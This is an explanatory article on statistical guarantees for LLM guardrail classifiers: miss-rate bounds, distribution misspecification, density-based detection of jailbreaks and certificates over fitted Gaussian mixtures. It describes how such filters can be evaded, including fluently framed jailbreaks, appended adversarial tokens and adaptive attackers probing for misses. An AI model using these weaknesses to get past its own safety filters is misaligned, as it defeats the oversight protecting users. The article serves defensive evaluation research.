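# Safety guarantees that depend on a learned model of the threat distribution

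## What a guarantee relative to a distribution says

Companies that offer large language models usually place filters around them. A common kind is the guardrail classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or responses for harmfulness and blocks those above a threshold. Nobody can test such a filter on every possible prompt, so researchers' guarantees about it are mostly statistical. They bound how often the filter fails on inputs drawn from a probability distribution, which someone has fitted to data, sampled from a collection or written down by hand.

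The claim "this filter misses at most 1% of attacks" doesn't specify which attacks are counted. They could be those in a public test set, those that arrived last month, or those that people will send next year once they know the filter exists. The same filter can have very different miss rates on different sets of attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) tested one off-the-shelf detector, from the company ProtectAI, on two public collections of prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The detector missed 88% of the attacks in one collection and 55% in the other.

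### The parts of the claim

Spelled out, the claim needs six things:

- a system, here the filter at one version and one threshold;
- a rule that counts an outcome as harmful, which settles what a "miss" is;
- an assumed distribution, q, from which the test attacks come;
- a threat distribution, p, the real distribution of harmful inputs that the deployed filter will meet;
- a bound, here 1%;
- a confidence level, because the evidence for the bound is a finite sample.

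A researcher can prove a certificate, which is a bound on the failure probability under the learned distribution q, together with the conditions under which the bound holds. The people who rely on the filter care about the true distribution p, which does not appear in the mathematics. Any difference between q and p is misspecification, which causes most of the problems with these guarantees.

Researchers specify q in several ways. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The user writes a program that assembles random prompts from a graph of concepts, and the program defines q. The user can then require, for instance, that the response to a random harm-eliciting prompt be safe with probability at least 0.99.

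More often, q is a list of prompts that somebody collected. To get from the list to a distribution, one has to assume that the list is a random sample from something larger. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. If a filter catches all 520 prompts on a list, its miss rate on that list is zero, with no uncertainty. Confidence levels are needed when the list is used to estimate the miss rate across a larger population.

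A researcher can also fit a formula, as Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions) to the vectors that a guardrail classifier computes for harmful texts just before its decision. This kind of model has a density, a function whose value is higher where the model predicts more data per unit of volume. To get a probability from a density, one has to add it up over a region, so a region of high density but tiny volume may hold hardly any of the data.

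The harm rule deserves as much suspicion as q. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) call this rule a safety oracle, meaning any function that labels an output "harmless" or "harmful", such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their bounds therefore concern whatever the oracle flags. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criterion a researcher cares about from the judge who applies it in the experiment, and show how much the two can differ. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts filed under political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be plainly fine for two. A failure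 rate over that set, however precise, therefore measures something other than harm.

Judges also make mistakes on well-chosen prompts. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation. Let R be a model's true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then, on average,

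FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts, and the judge recognises half of those failures and raises no false alarms. The measured failure rate is then 1%, and a larger test would reduce the random error in that figure without correcting the bias. Feng and colleagues address this by estimating the judge's rates of missed failures and false alarms from a small set of human-labelled examples, then adding a margin for the uncertainty in those estimates.

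Two smaller details of the event are easy to miss: what its probability is conditioned on, and how many tries the attacker gets. Jawad and colleagues define the missed-attack rate as the probability that the filter passes an input, given that the input is malicious. A filter that blocks everything has a missed-attack rate of zero, so they also report the share of harmless inputs that get through. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt that draws a harmful response from a model 1% of the time has a 98% probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

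### Average case and worst case

The 1% claim is an average-case guarantee. The alternative is a worst-case guarantee, which rules out failure anywhere in a stated set S:

- average case: for x drawn from q, the probability that the filter fails on x is at most 1%;
- worst case: for every x in S, the filter does not fail on x.

Classical verification of neural networks aims to cover the worst case. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, describes it as trying to prove that every input meeting one condition leads to an output meeting another. The proof uses no distribution, so a wrong distribution can't invalidate it, but the set S of inputs that meet the first condition may leave out real threats. If the threat distribution puts 30% of its probability outside S, the failure rate could still be as high as 30%.

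Kezins and colleagues computed both kinds of certificate for the same three toxicity classifiers. For the worst case, they drew boxes around the vectors of known harmful texts and tested whether each classifier would flag every point inside. No classifier did so in any configuration. For the average case, they computed the probability that a classifier would flag a random point from the fitted Gaussian mixture, and this probability varied between classifiers. The two results are compatible because a box in hundreds of dimensions contains a lot of empty space, and a single unflagged point there is enough to fail the worst-case test, whether or not any real text lands there.

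An average-case guarantee allows failures as long as q puts little probability on them. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking the compilers that turn neural networks into efficient code, states that a positive verdict permits rare violations and does not imply worst-case robustness. Conversely, a worst-case impossibility result does not imply a high average error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) contains such a result for guardrails, an "infinite-error result", and says that it puts no positive lower bound on the average error. Infinitely many inputs can have a total probability of one in a billion. How reassuring that low probability is depends on whether inputs arrive more or less at random or from someone searching for the ones that cause failures.

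Many published guarantees combine a worst-case part with a part that is relative to a distribution. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers an attacker who takes a harmful request and appends up to d tokens (word fragments) chosen to confuse the safety filter. The defence erases up to d tokens from the prompt and runs the filter on each shortened version as well as on the whole. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the defence also blocks the padded prompt, whatever the attacker appended. That part of the guarantee is worst-case, but the rate at which the filter recognises original requests is an average over a particular collection. A filter built on the model Llama 2 caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. That figure may not hold for real requests unlike those in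 AdvBench, though the argument about appended text still would.

Conversely, a guarantee can give average-case assurance about a worst-case property. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally demanding worst-case check on each input with a substitute that needs less computation, and controls the probability, over future data, that the substitute approves an input that is not robust.

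### Three hundred attacks without a miss

Researchers commonly use the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) to get from a test result to a claim such as "at most 1%". They draw n attacks independently from q, run the filter on each, and count the misses, k. The upper limit is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%. Higher rates would make k or fewer misses even less likely, so the method rules them out at 95% confidence.

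With no misses the algebra is short. If the true miss rate is r, the chance that the filter catches all of 300 independent attacks is (1 − r)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or just under 1%. Medical statisticians use the same formula for side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. A handy approximation is 3/n.

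A filter with a true miss rate of 2% would get through 300 attacks without a miss about 0.2% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% about 5% of the time. At 0.5% the chance is 22%, so even a filter with half the claimed miss rate would usually miss at least one attack. One miss in 300 raises the upper bound to 1.57%, and three, an observed rate of exactly 1%, raise it to about 2.6%. To certify 1%, a tester needs 299 attacks with no misses or 473 with one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299. Larger tests with no misses give tighter bounds, which Kaur puts at 0.57% for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

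These are one-sided limits. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so 300 clean attacks give an upper limit of 1.22%. Anyone comparing two certificates should check which version each one uses. Statisticians call the interval "exact" because its coverage never falls below the stated level, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that it is often wider than necessary. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

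The 95% means that if many teams tested many filters with this procedure, at most 5% of their bounds, in the long run, would lie below the true miss rate. It does not apply when a team tries twenty filters on the same attacks and reports the best, since that filter may have done best by luck. Jawad and colleagues, who choose among candidate instructions for a guardrail, correct for this in one of their procedures by dividing the permitted error equally among the candidates. With twenty candidates, 300 attacks without a miss would then support a bound of about 2%.

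Test sets violate the independence condition most often. People write the prompts from templates and paraphrases, so a filter that catches one prompt in a family tends to catch the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of only 0.1, three hundred prompts in families of ten carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

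These corrections all concern sampling from q, and none addresses attacks that come from elsewhere. Kaur argues this without statistics. Suppose the filter fails only in some region A, where inputs from q almost never fall and inputs from p almost always do. The filter catches all 300 test attacks and the 1% bound under q is correct, but in use the filter misses nearly every attack. Nothing in the test results would distinguish this case from one in which the filter works. Any conclusion about p requires an assumption linking p to q, and the size of the possible error depends on that link. Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate their own certificate.

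The link is hard to check because p is mostly unobserved. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were clearly separated from the queries. However, the queries were ordinary traffic, which attack prompts need not resemble. The harmful prompts need to be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

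A claim like "at most 1%" can therefore go wrong in four separate places, and drawing more attacks from q repairs only a shortage of samples:

- The sample may be too small, so that a clean result is compatible with a miss rate well above the one claimed.
- The labels may be wrong, because the judge counts harmful outcomes as harmless or the reverse.
- The assumed distribution may differ from the threat distribution, so that the bound is correct for attacks that the filter will seldom meet.
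- An adaptive attacker, one who chooses inputs in response to the defence, may search for whatever the filter misses, and then p shifts after the test is over.

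## Detecting unusual inputs by their density

A developer who cannot describe the attacks a system will face can instead describe its harmless use, because examples of that are plentiful. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed a detector based on this idea for checking neural networks. The developer fits a density f to known data, picks a threshold that f exceeds on 95% of that data, and flags any new input whose density falls below it. The developer hopes that flagged inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they did not come from the distribution that produced the known data.

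This method doesn't require anyone to collect attacks, which is an advantage when attacks keep changing. But it assumes that harmful inputs fall where f is low, and researchers working with image data found that this kind of assumption fails easily.

### Photographs and house numbers

Good density models for images arrived in the 2010s, but in 2018 the method failed a test that looked easy. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to compute densities for pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. On average, the house numbers got higher densities than new CIFAR-10 photographs. In bits per dimension, the usual unit, where a lower figure means a higher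 density, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and the photographs 3.464. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image.

Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other types of density model. A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave higher density to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher density to the photographs.

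Oddly, the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything that looks like a house number. The same group's follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), starts from this puzzle.

### Typical sets

In a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the density is highest at the centre, but samples almost never fall near it. If the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density at distance r from the centre is r²/2 nats below its peak (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 1,000. A typical sample therefore lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, where the log density is 500 nats below the peak.

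Samples end up there because the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^999, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 31.6. Fewer than one sample in 10^20 lands within 25 of the centre. Yet the density is highest at the centre, so the basic detector would accept that point before any other.

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test whether an input's log density is close to the average for the known data, and flag the input if the density is too high or too low. The inputs that pass make up the typical set. In the Gaussian example, the test statistic is ½|r² − 1000|, which stays below about 44 for 95% of samples and equals 500 at the centre. They applied the test to batches of images, using Glow trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged all batches of ten house numbers and 1% of batches of ordinary photographs. It flagged 42% of house-number batches when each contained two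 images, and this drop matters for a guardrail that has to judge one prompt at a time.

The test also misses some unusual inputs. In the same Gaussian example, a point whose first coordinate is √1000 and whose other coordinates are all zero lies at exactly the right distance, so it passes, although no real sample would have a coordinate anywhere near that large. The test can also fail on images. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces assigned CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same distribution of log densities as the faces, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the test could not reliably reject the photographs without rejecting faces too.

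### Complexity and likelihood ratios

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) found in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that simpler images have higher density. When they smoothed images of random noise in steps until each was a single colour, the density rose. Across a dozen image collections, the compressed size of an image and its log density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9.

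Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard identity. For data from any distribution Q,

average of log f(x) = −KL(Q‖f) − H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly f fits Q. The second, the entropy, measures how varied the data from Q are and does not depend on f. On this account, the model fits house numbers worse than photographs, but house numbers are so much less varied that their average log density is still higher.

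The developer can remove the entropy term by scoring each input with a likelihood ratio, f(x)/g(x), instead of f(x) alone, where g is a second, more general model. H(Q) appears in the averages of both log f(x) and log g(x), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as g, so their score subtracts the compressed size of the image from its negative log density. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains g on randomly corrupted copies of the known data, so that g learns the background but not the content. In the paper's bacterial DNA data, density depended heavily on how many of the letters in a sequence were G or C, and that number reveals little about whether a bacterium is new.

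The table gives results as AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Scoring inputs at random would give 0.5.

| Source | Known data | Unfamiliar data | Density alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrà and colleagues (Glow) | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Serrà and colleagues (Glow) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, similar photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 |
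| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Ren and colleagues | Bacteria known by 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The ratios fix the embarrassing case but help much less when the unfamiliar data resemble the known data. They also depend on a guess about what the outliers will look like. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption by testing it on other outliers, which were greyscale photographs for the image task and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the DNA task. Likelihood ratios can give a proved bound when they are used to limit a model's outputs, but they come with no proved bound when they are used as detection scores.

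### Why a perfect density is not enough

None of these repairs settles whether a better-fitting model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that it would not. They start from the principle that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how it is represented. With unlimited data, a detector should therefore classify inputs the same way after any continuous, invertible change of variables. Density detectors do not, because such a change divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches the space there.

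Which inputs have low density depends on how the data are recorded. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is more unusual than another. Recording Y = X² instead loses no information, since the square root recovers X, but it crowds the small values together and spreads out the large ones. The density of Y at a point y is 1/(2√y). The outcomes x = 0.1 (y = 0.01) and x = 0.9 (y = 0.81), which had equal densities before, now have densities of 5 and about 0.56. A detector that flags the 5% of data with the lowest density would flag every x above 0.95 if the developer recorded X², but every x below 0.05 if the developer recorded √X.

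Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, an invertible change of variables that alters only one coordinate can make the true density equal nearly any scores assigned to the inputs. Requiring a familiar overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help, because in two or more dimensions another change of variables can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution. The typicality test fails in the same way because it also uses only densities.

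In one of their illustrations, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would see the white pixels as the anomalies, but a perfect density detector flags only the dark grey. The blacks spread over 1,000 times as much volume in colour space as the whites, so the two have the same density.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely warp data like this on purpose, but reply that the default coordinates are also accidental, because they depend on camera settings, image processing and downsampling. That seems right, but their theorem only rules out a general guarantee and doesn't establish how often a particular detector fails on ordinary data.

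A second objection is that photographs and house numbers may never overlap. If so, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers zero density, and the 2018 result would come from poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem grant that poor fit may partly explain the result. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise makes any two such distributions overlap, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the region where normal data can occur.

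Their own remedy is to bring in prior knowledge openly, which means someone must choose a representation that suits the task and justify the choice. A likelihood ratio is one way to bring in such knowledge. A change of variables divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same, but the developer must supply the second distribution, which is an explicit guess about where anomalies come from. Bishop had already observed that a plain density threshold is also a likelihood ratio, with a uniform distribution as the denominator. So a detector with no explicit model of attacks still assumes that they are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the developer used. This assumption changes with the coordinates, because attacks spread evenly over X are not spread evenly over X².

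Any detector must rely on some assumption about the outliers. If every real attack falls inside the region that the detector accepts, no amount of harmless data will reveal this, which is much the same point that Kaur made about test attacks. Learning theorists study which restrictions on the outliers are enough. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets close to the best achievable error with high probability. Fang derives a condition that every learnable case must meet and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. Some of these impossibility theorems may not apply to practical problems, and Fang gives exact conditions under which several such problems are learnable.

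*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the pessimism comes from a strict definition that requires one sample size to be enough for every case. Several negative results turn positive if the number of examples may depend on the case. This is only limited help for a certificate, because a developer who does not know which case applies cannot tell how many examples are enough.

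### Jailbreaks as outliers

Text is discrete, and relabeling a string does not change its probability, so the proofs above do not carry over directly. Le Lan and Dinh point out that splitting text into tokens reintroduces arbitrary choices. However, recent detectors for language models mostly score vectors that a network computes from the text, and their developers can choose from many networks, layers and distance measures. These detectors usually target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

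In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of typical sets to text almost unchanged. They found that vectors for 10,000 harmless texts, in 1,024 dimensions, form a hollow shell around their mean, much like the Gaussian samples. Their detector computes statistics on how each new prompt relates to its nearest neighbours in a pool of harmless prompts, using three different text encoders, and fits an outlier model to those statistics. At a threshold that catches 95% of the offensive texts in the OffensEval benchmark, the best version flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best rival method.

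Part of that gap may have little to do with harm. The harmless examples came from collections of chatbot instructions, while OffensEval consists of social media posts, so a detector could do well by telling the genres apart. The tests in other languages have the same weakness. Ganguly and colleagues trained only on English and compared the harmful text in each benchmark with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged everything not in English would have scored well. Their result on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, is better evidence. They report 75% fewer false refusals than with traditional methods.

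The method rests on a claim that attacks are "by definition" out-of-distribution, because they must deviate from natural language. That holds for attacks that append strings of gibberish, but it is doubtful for those in *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026), which wrap a harmful goal in fluent, plausible prose, such as a film script whose hero explains how to cheat in an online exam. To detect these, Farzam and colleagues train a small network to split a model's activations (its internal vectors) into one part for the goal of a prompt and another for its framing. They then fit a mean and covariance to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flag prompts whose framing vectors lie too far from that distribution. A variant that also uses harmful examples to choose the best layer reached accuracies between 74% and 94% on eight models. The approach assumes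 in advance that attacks are unusual in their framing, which is the kind of prior knowledge Le Lan and Dinh ask for.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, use the path a prompt takes through the model. The method, published in June 2026, works in three steps:

- It stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer of the model.
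- For a new prompt, it ranks all the references by distance at each layer and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. An ordinary prompt has low ranks throughout. A jailbreak tends to sit near harmful references in some layers and drift towards harmless ones later.
- It fits an isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, to the sequences of ranks from harmless prompts, and flags the sequences that stand out.

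Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four models and ten attacks, and it had the best AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations, with a mean of 0.940. They also tested it against attackers who knew the defence. Using ranks partly protects against the change-of-variables problem, because stretching all distances equally leaves the order of neighbours unchanged. A transformation that changes which prompts are neighbours would still change the result.

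### What a good score leaves open

Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.94 can miss different shares of attacks, even when both flag 5% of harmless prompts. Suppose the first scores 94% of attacks as more suspicious than every harmless prompt and the other 6% as less suspicious than all of them. It misses 6% of attacks. If the second detector's scores for attacks and harmless prompts instead form overlapping bell curves of equal width, it misses about 29%. The AUROC and the missed-attack rate also depend on which attacks the researchers ran.

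The threshold controls the false refusal rate. If a developer sets it so that 5% of held-out harmless prompts exceed it, then 5% of new harmless prompts from the same source will too, apart from sampling error. Farzam and colleagues derive their cutoff from a formula for Gaussian data, so their false refusal rate is 5% only if the framing vectors are also roughly Gaussian. Neither method gives a bound on missed attacks. For example, one of the neighbourhood statistics in *Trust The Typical* indicates whether a prompt falls inside the region that harmless prompts cover. If 30% of attacks fall outside that region, then in theory, with unlimited reference data, this statistic singles out only those 30%. Whether the figure is 30% or 90% depends only on the threat distribution. Ganguly and colleagues prove that their statistics can distinguish two distributions in several such cases, and note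 that this does not supply a threshold.

Test sets with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, like those Zhang and colleagues used, also make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. On one model, their method caught 95% of attacks of one type while flagging 5% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch 95 of them and also flag 4,995 harmless prompts, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

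Many of those false alarms will be harmless prompts that are rare. A density model fitted to everyday requests assigns low density to a question in a minority language or about an obscure branch of chemistry, and it may assign high density to a harmful request in plain words. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) therefore reports false alarms on harmless prompts from unfamiliar domains separately, using the threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate on the test's harmless prompts.

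Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. They set seven rival detectors to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, and these detectors flagged between 3% and 55% of the harmless but sensitive-sounding ones. Their own method flagged 2%, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from OR-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied the test prompts. Adding such prompts to the rivals' training data reduced their false alarms, though the worst still flagged 27% and most of the rivals then caught fewer attacks. The new method evidently benefited both from its representation and from having examples of unusual prompts that were known to be harmless.

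## Certifying a safety filter against a fitted distribution of harmful prompts

In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues published certificates for guardrail classifiers. These certificates concern missed attacks, unlike guarantees for a detector fitted to harmless prompts. The calculation is exact, but only for the distribution they fitted to harmful prompts.

### From prompts to points

Researchers who verify image classifiers often prove that the answer stays the same for every picture within a small distance of a known one. This works badly for text, where one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original. Kezins and colleagues therefore worked with the numbers that a classifier computes from the text. Their classifiers handle a prompt in four steps:

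1. A language model turns the whole prompt into one vector, h, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.
2. A linear head multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant: z = w·h + b. The number z is the logit.
3. The sigmoid function converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1: f = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
4. The filter flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

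The score always rises with the logit, so a threshold τ on the score is equivalent to a threshold t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) on the logit. A score of 0.48 corresponds to a logit of −0.08, and 0.13 to −1.90. Computing the logit from the vector h takes only addition and multiplication, which makes exact certificates possible even for a model with eight billion parameters. However, the proof covers none of the layers that produce h.

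Kezins and colleagues built three filters from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained them on *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled conversations compiled at the chip company NVIDIA for training such filters. For the harmful region, they used 10,000 harmful records from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, all written by the language model GPT-3. Each filter mapped each of these 10,000 records to a point in its vector space.

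### The worst corner of a box

The simplest region to draw around those points is a box, which limits each coordinate to a range l_i ≤ h_i ≤ u_i. The logit is a sum with one term per coordinate, so one can minimise each term separately. The worst corner h* has

- h*_i = l_i where the weight w_i is zero or positive;
- h*_i = u_i where w_i is negative.

If the score at h* exceeds τ, the filter flags every point in the box. If it doesn't, h* is a counterexample. For example, suppose a two-dimensional box has 1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 4, and the logit is 2h₁ − h₂. The centre, (2, 2), has a logit of 2 and a score of 0.88. The worst corner, h* = (1, 4), has a logit of −2 and a score of 0.12, so the box fails at a threshold of τ = 0.48.

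Kezins and colleagues rotated their boxes so that the sides followed the directions in which the points varied most, which leaves less empty space inside. They took this method from Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), who drew rotated boxes around a sentence and altered versions of it in *NLP Verification*. A box around thousands of different hateful statements has to be much larger, so Kezins and colleagues also grouped the points into clusters and gave each cluster its own box.

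All the boxes failed at both thresholds Kezins and colleagues tried, and high dimension alone would make this likely. Suppose the vectors have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates with equal spread and equal weight, and the box extends four standard deviations either way along each, which is about as far as the extremes of 10,000 Gaussian samples. In a real sample, the effects of high and low coordinates on the logit mostly cancel, but at the box's worst corner every coordinate lowers it. The logit there is 4 × √1000 ≈ 126 of its own standard deviations below its average, which is lower than any sample would ever reach.

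A tighter region would help only a little. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) proposed limiting verification to inputs that a fitted density model treats as likely, because checking the whole input space turns up errors on meaningless inputs. In the same example, the smallest region that holds 95% of a Gaussian is a ball with a radius of about 33 standard deviations, and its worst point is still about 33 standard deviations below the average logit.

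A box also fails, however tightly it fits, if it contains a harmful record that scores below the filter's threshold. Among the 10,000 harmful records, the lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. Kezins and colleagues take these scores as confirmation that the counterexamples reflect real misclassifications, not just empty corners of the boxes. The scores do show that the filters pass some records labelled harmful, but running the filters on the 10,000 records would show this without a box.

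The boxes also covered the harmful points poorly. For Llama, the recall of a single box fell to 23%, and several boxes improved this only marginally. Kezins and colleagues suggest that a large model may be accurate because it spreads harmful prompts over a wide space, which also makes them hard to enclose.

### The mass above the threshold

A Gaussian mixture avoids the worst-corner problem because it gives empty corners almost no probability. The mixture has K components, each with a weight π_c, a mean vector μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian. Under component c, the logit therefore has mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c w. The share of the fitted distribution that the filter flags is

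P = Σ_c π_c × [1 − Φ((t − m_c)/s_c)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Kezins and colleagues call P the certified probability. The missed-attack rate under the assumed distribution is 1 − P.

They computed it at two thresholds, which they set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen records. The "optimal" threshold maximises the share of harmful records flagged plus the share of harmless records passed. The "pessimistic" threshold equals the lowest score of any harmful record, so the filter misses none of them. The two thresholds are the same for Llama. The last two columns of the table follow from the precision (the share of flagged records that were harmful) and recall that Kezins and colleagues report for the 200 records.

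| Filter | Gaussians | Threshold | Certified mass | Harmful flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.48 (optimal) | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 1 | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 0.37 (optimal) | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.80 (both) | 80% | 100 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raises BERT's certificate from 55% to 100% but reduces its precision from 0.93 to 0.63. The filter then blocks 59% of harmless records, up from 6%, which is too many for a general chatbot. Half the records in this test were harmful, so precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful prompts are rarer.

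The certified mass depends only on harmful prompts, which is why GPT-2 has the best certificate at the optimal thresholds even though it is the worst of the three models at telling harmful records from harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.82, against 0.96 for BERT and 0.99 for Llama. Like a missed-attack rate, the certificate is of little use for choosing a filter without the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

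Kezins and colleagues also describe the coverage of GPT-2 and Llama as robust across thresholds. This is fair for GPT-2, whose coverage ranges only from 90% to 98%. Llama has only one threshold, so its 80% is a single measurement entered twice and can't show robustness across thresholds.

Although the fit takes place in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, P in the formula depends only on the weights π_c and on the mean and spread of one number, the logit. A tester could therefore run the filter on the 10,000 records and measure the fraction that clear the threshold. If the records are independent, the 95% interval would be about one percentage point either way, without any Gaussian assumption. The mixture adds a smooth curve that extends beyond the observed scores, and its usefulness depends on whether the curve has the right shape.

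### Checking the BERT certificate

BERT's mixture has a single component, so the two published percentages nearly determine its curve. Let the logit of a harmful prompt have mean m and standard deviation s. A certified mass of 55% at the threshold of 0.48 puts the mean slightly above that threshold:

(m + 0.080)/s = 0.126.

The 100% at 0.13 must be rounded, since a Gaussian always leaves something below any threshold. If it means at least 99.5%, then

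(m + 1.901)/s ≥ 2.576.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 1.821/s ≥ 2.450, so s is at most about 0.74. At that value the mean is 0.013, which corresponds to a score of 0.50.

On the fitted curve, BERT's optimal threshold is almost in the middle of the harmful prompts, where they are densest. A small change in the threshold therefore changes the verdict on many of them, which makes the certificate very sensitive to it. If s is 0.74, a threshold of 0.30 would certify about 88% of the mass. Kezins and colleagues instead attribute the drop to 55% to a "sparsely populated safety margin".

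The lower tail can be compared with an actual record. BERT's lowest score among the 10,000, 0.070, corresponds to a logit of −2.59, which is

(2.59 + 0.01)/0.74 ≈ 3.5

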